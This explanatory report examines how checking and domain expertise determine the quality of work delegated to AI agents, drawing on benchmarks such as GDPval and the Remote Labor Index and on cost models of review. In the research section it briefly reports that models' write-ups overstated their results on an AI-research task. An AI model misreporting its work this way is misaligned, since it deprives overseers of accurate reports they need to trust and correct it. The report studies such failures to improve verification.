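# Checking and domain expertise: what decides the quality of work delegated to AI

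## Delegation, checking and quality: the basic terms

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a whole task and receiving a finished product, called the *deliverable*, such as a market report, a corrected spreadsheet or a working change to a computer program. Asking a chatbot what a word means is not delegation. Deliverables vary a good deal in quality, depending partly on the AI system and partly on how well people described the task, whether anybody checked the result, and how much the checker knew about the subject.

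*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead describes an arrangement in which the AI system executes the task and the human worker stays responsible for the result. This is closer to the position of a lawyer or an accountant, who must answer a client's complaint even if software did the work.

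### From brief to deliverable

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which let it do things such as open files, search the web and run code. The agent draws up a plan from a written instruction, called the brief, and then acts one step at a time, using the result of each step to choose the next. For example, it might open a spreadsheet and decide what to do based on the contents. This loop runs until the model treats the task as finished or a limit on time or money stops it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for engineers who test agents, warns that mistakes can carry over from one step to the next and compound.

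The guide also distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A person who has read only the agent's closing message does not yet know whether it does.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervision of coding agents into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. In older automation, such as autopilots and industrial robots, the supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands. A language model mostly removes the need for translation, because the plan in ordinary words is already the instruction (plan). The agent fills any gaps in it by guessing. While the agent works, the person may watch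 and correct it (monitor) or do something else (wait). Once it has finished, the person compares the result with what they wanted (review), then may send it back with further instructions (teach) or repair it by hand (manual fix). Both lead to another review. Some people then record what they learned in a file that the agent will read next time (update assets). Although the scheme comes from programmers, little in it is specific to programming.

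Reviewing an agent's work at the end is enough only if its steps can still be undone. For example, a reviewer can't correct an email that the agent has already sent instead of leaving as a draft. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the traits of a task for this reason.

### A forecast built on the wrong column

Suppose a maker of garden furniture wants a sales forecast for next year. The sales manager gives an agent the order records and asks for monthly figures for four regions, a chart and a two-page memo. The records have one column for orders placed and another for amounts invoiced after cancellations. Last year customers ordered $12.0 million of furniture and cancelled $1.8 million of it, so the firm invoiced $10.2 million. The agent uses the orders column, assumes 5% growth and forecasts $12.6 million. The same method applied to the invoiced column would have given $10.7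 million. The forecast is about 18% too high, so the firm will buy too much timber.

The deliverable is nevertheless complete. *Completeness* means that every requested part is there, and the manager has four regions, twelve months, a chart and a memo. But the deliverable lacks *validity*, the soundness of its method and conclusions. Anyone can check completeness by comparing the deliverable with the brief. Validity here depends on a fact about the business that is in neither the chart nor the memo.

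*Verification*, or checking, is finding out by any means whether a deliverable is correct and fit for its purpose. *Review* is verification by a person who reads or tests the deliverable and has the power to accept, correct or reject it. An *automated check* is verification by software, such as a set of tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or another AI model. A script that adds up the regions and compares the sum with the total would pass the furniture forecast. A script that compares last year's figure with the firm's accounts would catch the mismatch between $12.0 million and $10.2 million, but only if someone had thought to write it.

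*Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject of the task, as distinct from skill in using AI. People who have it are the most likely to think of a useful check. A sales manager who remembers last year's revenue, or knows how many customers cancel in a wet spring, has a reason to question figures that don't fit. Someone who writes excellent prompts but has never seen the firm's accounts can ask the agent to double-check its work, but may get back the same figures with only the arithmetic confirmed.

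The *detection rate* of a check is the share of unsatisfactory deliverables that it catches. If ten out of a hundred forecasts use the wrong column and reviewers catch six, the detection rate is 60% and the other four go out to the buyers. A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, so readers also need to know the number of false alarms. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that one should have rejected or corrected. The manager who forwards the $12.6 million forecast is over-relying on the agent in this instance, even if the agent has a good record.

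### Why checking can be cheap or dear

For some tasks the difference between doing and checking is enormous. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, takes the sudoku as a standard case. To solve one, a person tries many candidates against many constraints. To check one, it is enough to confirm that the printed clues still stand and that each row, column and box holds every digit from 1 to 9 once. A quotation with a citation is similar. A search of the source for the words settles whether the passage occurs there, and the search needs no judgement at all. (Whether the passage supports the claim that somebody has hung on it takes longer, since then one has to read around it.)

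Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to verify, because any layperson can soon tell whether it works. That seems right only for the parts a layperson can see. A layperson cannot tell by clicking through the site whether it stores passwords safely.

For tasks at the other end, the checker has to redo much of the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) breaks the verification of a scientific argument into steps: find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including the unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, and judge whether the method suits the question. The error in the furniture forecast is an unstated assumption that orders are the same as sales, so a reader who checks the memo line by line will find no false sentence about it.

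Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, an essay on handing research work to AI agents, explain why checking takes effort. A person who does an analysis comes to understand it along the way. A person who receives one has to rebuild the chain of reasoning before judging any step in it, and judging whether a statistical method fits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. Feng and Liu even claim that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. They argue this without measuring it, and good tests would make the script easier to review. It is harder to think of anything that would do the same for a strategy memo. The reviewer of a memo that recommends opening shops in Poland must look into rents and competitors, and must also consider the options that the memo leaves out. The final proof comes years later, and only if the firm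 opens the shops. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, makes a similar distinction for financial firms. Checking takes far less effort than producing when the task is to copy defined fields out of a document, and nearly as much as deciding when the task is mostly judgement.

Checking also comes in degrees. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a reviewer who spends effort s on a deliverable that contains an error finds the error with probability

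φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs),

where α stands for that reviewer's ability to find errors. Take a reviewer who finds half of the errors in the first hour. The formula gives 75% after two hours and 87.5% after three, so each further hour adds half as much as the hour before. With α at zero the probability stays at zero for any s, which is to say that a reviewer who cannot recognise the error gains nothing by reading longer. Huang and colleagues assume in addition that the cost of effort climbs, because the early checks pick up conspicuous errors and the deeper ones require recalculation, outside sources or a consultation with an expert. These are assumptions about the usual shape of the thing, and single errors need not obey them. The wrong column might survive ten hours of reading and fall to one telephone call to the accounts department.

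Wei observes that work done in advance can reduce the effort of checking. An answer key lets anybody mark a hard mathematics problem, and a thorough set of tests does something similar for code. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so this saves the most effort when many deliverables of the same kind will follow.

### Four measures of quality

To compare AI deliverables with human ones, researchers need a measure of quality that a grader can apply. They mostly use one of four.

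In a *blind comparison*, a grader who knows the occupation sees the request and two unlabelled deliverables, one by a professional and one by an AI system, and picks the better or declares a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method. Results are usually summarised as a *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI deliverable at least as good as the professional's. An AI that wins 30 comparisons in 100, ties 20 and loses 50 has a win-or-tie rate of 50%, which sounds like equality even though the professional won 50 comparisons to the AI's 30. The rate is also relative, so a forecast can win even when both forecasts rest on the same mistake. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing deliverable was, so a loss due to a clumsy chart counts the same as one due to a ruinous error. Graders can also be biased. They may recognise the AI's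 style despite the missing labels, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that judges who compare answers in pairs show bias towards length and position on the page.

*Acceptance* is closer to ordinary working life. It measures whether the client would take the report, or whether the maintainer, the person in charge of a software project, would let the change in. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies this measure to code. Its graders asked whether a change could go into the project without substantial further work, and looked at documentation, formatting and readability as well as at whether the code did its job. Acceptance covers many such things that nobody would think to list. But it depends on who is accepting, and METR notes that large, mature projects insist on standards that many others do without.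 It also depends on how well they review the work. The sales manager who never opens the workbook will accept the furniture forecast even if it is wrong. To save reviewers' time, researchers sometimes show them only part of the work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers saw only code changes that had already passed automated tests, and the rest counted as rejected. Any change that failed the tests but that a maintainer would have accepted was therefore wrongly counted as rejected.

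A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with points, written before grading begins. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a collection of legal tasks with grades by practising attorneys, treats rubric scoring and pairwise comparison as the two dominant methods of benchmarking. Rubrics show where the points went, but they can miss errors that nobody foresaw. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives a spreadsheet example similar to the furniture forecast. Two attempts show the same correct totals, but one uses live formulas and the other uses pasted values that will go stale when the data change. They tie because no criterion covers this difference. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more alarming medical example, in which an answer with a safe dose and an answer with a hundred times that dose receive indistinguishable scores under the same rubric. A criterion can also be so vague that the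 score depends on who is marking.

*Passing tests* is the measure that takes the least effort to repeat. Tests are small programs that run or inspect the deliverable and return pass or fail. They suit code and the parts of a spreadsheet or database where the right result can be stated in advance, but not the quality of an explanation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two ways tests can fail. Overly strict tests reject correct work because they require details that the instructions never mentioned, while low-coverage tests let incomplete work through because they leave part of the request unchecked. The script that only adds up the four regions is a low-coverage test.

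### Which human?

"As good as a human" can refer to very different people. One standard is the typical worker, as in *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions under imperfect rules. It uses crowdworkers with some work experience and includes dummy questions to catch inattentive ones. Another standard is the professional with years of experience in the occupation, who does the task as part of their normal work. The most demanding standard is the professional with good pay, time to prepare and a reason to do well. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in the design of AI experiments, comes close to this last standard. It recruited specialists in the subject of each task and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two specialists attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

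The choice of human baseline can reverse the verdict on an AI system. Suppose that a typical worker produces a sound forecast 40% of the time, an experienced professional 60% of the time, and an AI system 70% of the time. The AI beats both. But if two professionals try independently and the better attempt is kept, the chance that at least one forecast is sound is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and the AI loses, even without extra pay or preparation for the professionals. Giving the AI two independent attempts would raise its figure to 91%, but in both cases somebody has to be able to tell a sound forecast from an unsound one.

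For this reason, a phrase like "expert level" conveys little on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, requires reports to state at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, a report must also state how the organisers motivated the participants and how long a typical question actually took. The reason given is that careless testing can underestimate people as well as models. Reports might also state whether the humans had AI help. The *TasteVal* specialists had AI help with writing code, but not with designing experiments or interpreting the results.

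None of the three standards is right for every purpose. The furniture maker should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise have prepared the forecast. If that is a trainee who would have picked the same column, the firm has lost nothing by using the agent. If it is a finance director, who would have known about the cancellations before opening the file, the agent has done worse.

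## How AI's work compares with that of skilled professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI systems with experienced professionals on ordinary office work. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, picking the ones in each sector that consist mainly of computer work and earn the most in total wages. The test has 1,320 tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare several such tests for the research group Epoch AI. In one task they describe, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation as an Excel file. The price list comes with the request, but the account manager has to look up the health standards that the quotation must meet.

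### The professionals and their graders

The people who wrote the GDPval tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They supplied requests based on their real work, usually with files attached, and the finished deliverables. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average, and some took weeks.

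These experts were clearly skilled, but it is less certain how hard they tried. Patwardhan and colleagues write that they paid the experts well, but Brand and Burnham found no details of the pay and warn that people without enough incentive may leave out some of the complications of real work. The comparison used only one human deliverable per task, whereas *TasteVal* kept the best of at least two.

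Patwardhan and colleagues tested the models on a public subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders from the same occupation compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable, without labels showing which was which. Each model therefore received nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Some clues to authorship remained. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the result depended a good deal on who was grading.

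### The first results

In September 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides and documents. GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, had a win rate of about 39% but was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. An employer who mainly wanted correct figures could reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

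Results varied widely with the format of the deliverable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. The low plain-text scores seem odd at first, since language models handle text best. One possible reason is that graders of plain text have only the content to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues mention another possible reason, that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

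Appearance also explains some of GPT-5's losses. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The new prompt eliminated the black squares, cut the share of badly formatted PowerPoint files to 64%, and raised the win rate by five percentage points, all without adding to the model's knowledge of accountancy or law.

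### How bad the losing deliverables were

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A bad deliverable was unfit for use but harmless, such as an incoherent one. A catastrophic deliverable, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, would have been dangerous if used. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's deliverable was better. In the rest, nearly half, the new expert found GPT-5's deliverable acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

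These are shares of the losses. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. That means at most about 18 in every 100 of its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use, and at most about 2 in 100 both lost and were catastrophic. The experts rated only GPT-5's work on this scale, so we can't tell from these figures how often a professional with 14 years' experience makes equally serious mistakes.

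Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter requests. They cut the originals to 42% of their length, on average, by leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The furniture maker's request for a sales forecast resembles these shortened requests. A full GDPval request would probably have told the agent which column to use, which would have given it a much better chance of producing a sound forecast.

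### GDPval scores in 2026

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham). The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, had 71% (50% wins and 21% ties), so it was three points behind overall but ten points behind in wins alone. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is less clear how the later scores were produced than the first ones. Brand and Burnham noted in February that OpenAI had not stated how many judges graded the newer models.

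No later win-or-tie rate seems to have been published. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores from GDPval-AA instead, and in September TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that GDPval was missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore have no public score comparing them with GDPval's professionals.

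GDPval-AA compares AI models with each other on GDPval's public tasks, without any human deliverables. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives the tasks to many models, and another AI model compares their deliverables two at a time. Artificial Analysis then converts the results into Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. OpenAI's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. That 254-point lead means odds of 10^(254/400), or about 4.3 to 1, so the judge should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol about 81% of the time.

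In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models released as late as November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points. The scale is fixed by setting an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably beat GPT-5.5's 84.9% against human professionals, but the ratings can't show by how much because no human has been rated.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Much of the work is visual or involves sound. One project requires using photographs to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours (the median was 11.5) and cost $633. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

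The 358 freelancers recruited for the study had done an average of 89 jobs and 2,341 hours of work on Upwork. They sold samples of their past work to the researchers for $41 on average, but they had originally done most of that work for clients, so they had a realistic motivation: a fee and probably a public review were at stake. People tend to choose good samples of their own work, so the human side of the comparison may be somewhat better than average.

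Graders looked at the brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI deliverable, and knew which was which. To pass, the AI deliverable had to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did and be acceptable to a reasonable client. Three graders judged each project, and the majority decided. They took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than GDPval's graders took. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of whether they would agree on a borderline case.

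In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%. Many failures were obvious to anyone who opened the files. Graders found about 36% of the AI deliverables incomplete, 18% corrupted or in unusable files, and 46% of poor quality. A deliverable could have several of these faults. One common failure was a video much shorter than the client had asked for, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In architectural projects, the same house sometimes looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

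According to Brand and Burnham, the agents had also been limited to one hour per project and had little of the relevant software. The organisers later extended the time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so these limits can't have been the main obstacle.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the top score in July 2026 as 16.1%.) By then each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, about twice the 20.8% in the same table for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic makes the model, but even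 if its figure is right, a client who gave such projects to Claude Fable 5.2 would have reason to reject nearly six in ten of the results.

Grading these projects is difficult to automate. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, and a grader has to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to make such checks and adjusted it until it matched the human graders on four earlier models. On newer models, it passed far too many deliverables. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human graders passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models roughly correctly, so an AI judge can be useful for a ranking like GDPval-AA but misleading about the share of work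 that a client would accept.

### Short written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks than either of these tests, but in a simpler form. It tests whether AI improves suddenly on narrow groups of tasks (crashing waves) or gradually on most tasks at once (rising tides). The researchers took tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

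The graders were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. In about 60,000 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal tasks had the lowest share of answers scoring at least 7, at 49.8%.

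No human did any of these tasks for the comparison. Graders imagined the "average worker", so that worker's skill and motivation are unknown. Six months' experience is also far less than the 14 years of GDPval's professionals, and a beginner may miss faults that an expert would see. Mertens and colleagues tried to remove careless graders by discarding and replacing about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible answers.

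The 60% is an average over old and new models, large and small, so it understates what the best models could do even in 2025. For tasks that take people an hour and a half, the figure for the leading models rose from about 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. But the scenarios are easier than real work. They did not require opening files, finding missing information or asking colleagues questions, and they excluded tasks for which a language model seemed useless.

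Mertens and colleagues also estimated how success depends on the length of a task. For a task that takes a person T minutes, their formula for the probability of a score of at least 7 is

p(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T))).

For a one-hour task this gives 63%, and for a ten-hour task 57%. So a task ten times as long lowers the chance of success by only six or seven percentage points. This is the main evidence for a rising tide, since a steep decline would mean that each new model suddenly mastered tasks of a certain length. (The formula describes all 41 models together.)

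### Research

Tests on research work have produced some of the best results and some of the worst. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It reached the right final answer on 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. Some of the human solutions used to grade the model turned out to contain errors, and several of its answers that had first been marked wrong were right. On this kind of work, the model did better than the solutions it was tested against, even though specialists had every reason to get them right.

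The calculations were well defined, in that somebody had already decided what to calculate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) left more for the models to work out. It tested whether they could invent a method for training AI as good as one that people had recently devised, which the models had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

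Epoch AI's human standard is very demanding because people in the field try many ideas, and a test like this uses one that worked. Most capable researchers would probably also fail to match it starting from nothing. The result shows that the two models could not replace the people who made this discovery, but it does not show how the models compare with an ordinary researcher who has the same budget.

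In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A client who checked only whether the code ran would have been satisfied. The researchers were about as well qualified to judge as anyone could be, since they had worked on the same questions, though they might also have been attached to their own approach. Two questions are also too few to estimate a success rate.

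### Why the results differ so much

Differences between the models explain only a small part of the spread in results. GPT-5 had a win rate of about 39% on GDPval, and its work passed on 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% and 6.3%. The model matters much more when the test stays the same. On the Remote Labor Index, scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% within 13 months. Any statement about what "AI" can do on such projects therefore needs a date. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* is from July 2026, but the newest model it covers is from August 2025.

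The skill of the human comparators does not seem to explain the gap either. The freelance projects cost about $22 per hour of work (average price divided by average time), while Patwardhan and colleagues valued their professionals' time at about $54 per hour, based on typical US wages. Pay is a crude measure of skill, and Upwork freelancers live in many countries, but if the AI systems had lost mainly because their human competitors were highly skilled, one would expect the systems to do worse on GDPval.

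Task length is a more natural explanation, since the freelance projects took about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but the evidence for it is mixed. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily after that. By the formula of Mertens and colleagues, going from 7 hours to 29 would lower success by only about four percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with length. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours.

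The type of deliverable probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects are mostly drawings, videos, sound and 3D models. An agent that can't see or hear its own work properly can't correct it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to this problem, and GPT-5's black squares were a mild case of it.

Projects with many parts also have more ways to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts that fail independently, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is unacceptable. An agent that gets each part right 84% of the time will complete about 17% of projects, while one that gets each part right 91.5% of the time will complete about 41%. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a moderate improvement in reliability could produce a jump like the one from Claude Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, to Claude Fable 5.2.

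The same work can get different results depending on how success is defined. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the success rate for the same answers is 60% if they only have to be usable and 27% if they have to be better than an average worker's. A final answer in physics is either right or wrong, and *TheoPhysEval* gave no marks for the choice of problem. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors who judged the agents' research had to be convinced by all of it.

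The tests also differ in how much of the work people had done before the AI began. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply all the information the task requires, as Brand and Burnham point out, so missing information can't explain the gap between those two. Missing information does help explain why GPT-5 did worse on the shortened GDPval requests, and probably why models did much better at physics calculations than at inventing a training method. In the physics test, an expert had already turned a vague interest into a precise question. High scores on such tests partly reflect the work of the people who wrote the questions, so an employer who gives the same model a two-line request should expect a lower success rate.

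## When delegation pays once checking is counted

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but its deliverables beat theirs only 39% of the time. An employer therefore has to pay an expert to read each deliverable and redo the ones that aren't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much of the 90-fold speed-up is left after this work.

### Try once, then fix it

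Suppose an expert gives a task to an AI system, reviews the deliverable, and then either accepts it or does the whole task by hand. The AI system works for M minutes and the review takes R minutes, whatever the result. With probability w the deliverable is good enough and the expert is finished. Otherwise the expert spends a further H minutes, the time the task would have taken without AI. This happens with probability 1 − w, so the expected time is

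T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

The gain is H/T, the time without AI divided by the time with it.

On GDPval's 220 public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. A 90-fold speed-up implies that M was about 404/90, or 4.5 minutes. With w = 0.39, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert saves 44 minutes and the gain is 1.12. Redoing rejected work takes 246 of the 360 minutes, more than twice as long as reviewing.

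Delegation saves time only if the expert work it spares on average, wH, exceeds the M + R minutes that every attempt takes. The break-even success rate is therefore (M + R)/H = 113.5/404, or about 28%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a win rate of 12.5%, so an expert who tried it first would have taken about 15% longer than one who worked without it. With o4-mini, which had a win rate of 29.1%, the expert would have been 1.02 times as fast as without it.

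The same formula applies to money. At typical US wages, the expert's time cost $361 for the task and $86 for the review, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. The gain is a factor of 1.18, and the break-even success rate is 24%.

Frey's *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution* defines net productivity as the time saved on the draft minus the time spent making sure of it, which Frey calls the verification tax. By that definition, GPT-5 would save about 290 minutes per task, or only 44 minutes if making sure includes redoing the failures. Frey's example of a success is customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% and the standardised tasks made its output easier to evaluate. This fits the formula, because quicker review lowers the success rate needed to break even. If an expert could check a GDPval deliverable in 10 minutes, a success rate of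 4% would be enough. If reviewing took as long as doing the task, even an AI system that never failed would save no time.

### Higher success rates and lower standards

GPT-5.5 had a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% in April 2026. If w is 0.85 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected time is 174 minutes and the gain is 2.3. Even at w = 1, the gain is only about 3.6, because the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing the work. These figures are illustrative, because they combine a 2026 success rate with review times from 2025, and experts may need more or less time to review newer models' work. They also count ties as successes, whereas GPT-5's 39% counts only wins.

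Counting only wins is a severe standard because the expert must redo every deliverable that doesn't beat a professional's, and few employers would insist on that. At most about 18 in 100 of GPT-5's deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. If all those that won or tied were usable, an expert who accepts any usable deliverable would keep about 82 in 100, and the gain from the same model would be 2.2 instead of 1.12.

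The review time is also a rough estimate. Software recorded how long graders took the first time they graded a task. A manager who had set the task might be quicker, because the graders had to get to know an unfamiliar task and compare at least two deliverables. But a manager might also need longer, because the graders had a professional's deliverable beside the AI's, which makes faults easier to see, and no client would complain to them about a fault they missed. The 404 minutes come from the professionals' own reports, which other experts in the occupation checked.

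The formula leaves out the time spent writing the brief, and an expert who spent 44 minutes explaining the task to GPT-5 would use up the entire saving. It also leaves out the review of human work, although a supervisor would often read a professional's deliverable too. If that review also takes 109 minutes, the total is 513 minutes by hand and 426 with GPT-5, and the gain rises from 1.12 to 1.20.

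### Asking again

An expert who rejects a deliverable can ask the AI system for another one instead of doing the task by hand. Each new attempt takes M + R minutes and has a chance w of saving H minutes, so it saves time on average under the same condition as the first attempt, when w is above 28%. If the expert keeps asking until a deliverable is acceptable, the expected time is (M + R)/w. This is 291 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.39 times as fast as doing the task by hand. For GPT-4o it is about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

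This calculation assumes that w stays the same after a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues expect it to rise because the expert will correct the instructions, and they expect reviews to get quicker with practice. But a failure is also a sign that the task is hard for the model. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 70% of the time on half of the tasks and 8% of the time on the other half, which averages 39%. About three-quarters of its failures then come from the hard half, and a second attempt at a failed task succeeds only about 23% of the time. That is below break-even, so the expert should stop after one attempt unless the first deliverable shows what was wrong with the instructions.

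### Reviewers who miss bad work

So far the expert has recognised every deliverable that isn't good enough. Real reviewers have a detection rate, d, below 100%. They redo only the bad deliverables they catch, so the expected time becomes

T = M + R + (1 − w)dH,

and the share of all deliverables that are bad and go out anyway is (1 − w)(1 − d). With w = 0.85, the results are as follows.

| Detection rate | Expected time (minutes) | Gain | Bad deliverables sent out |
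|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 174 | 2.3 | 0% |
| 90% | 168 | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 144 | 2.8 | 7.5% |
| 0% | 114 | 3.6 | 15% |

A firm that records only hours and finished tasks would count each missed error as a saving of nearly seven hours. The worst reviewer would therefore look the fastest, and the firm might promote them over better reviewers.

With a detection rate of 50%, the average cost per task is about $114 instead of $361, a saving of $247. Since 7.5% of deliverables are bad and still go out, the saving disappears if each of those costs the firm about $3,300 on average. With a detection rate of 90%, the break-even cost is about $15,000 per bad deliverable. The garden furniture maker, which would buy timber for $1.9 million of furniture it can't sell, could lose far more than either amount on a single forecast.

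A firm can also take a long time to notice its losses when expensive mistakes are rare. If 99 in 100 bad deliverables that a reviewer misses do no harm and the other one costs $500,000, the average cost per miss is $5,000. At that average, delegation loses money with the 50% reviewer and still pays with the 90% reviewer, but a firm might send out dozens of bad deliverables before it learned this. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

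The table also relies on the assumptions that the expert's own work is always good and that reviewers never reject a good deliverable. False alarms waste a lot of time when most deliverables are good. If the 90% reviewer also rejects one good deliverable in ten, the unnecessary work adds 34 minutes per task and the gain drops from 2.4 to 2.0. Review time is also fixed at 109 minutes in the table, though a reviewer who wants to catch more will usually have to read for longer.

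### The verification burden

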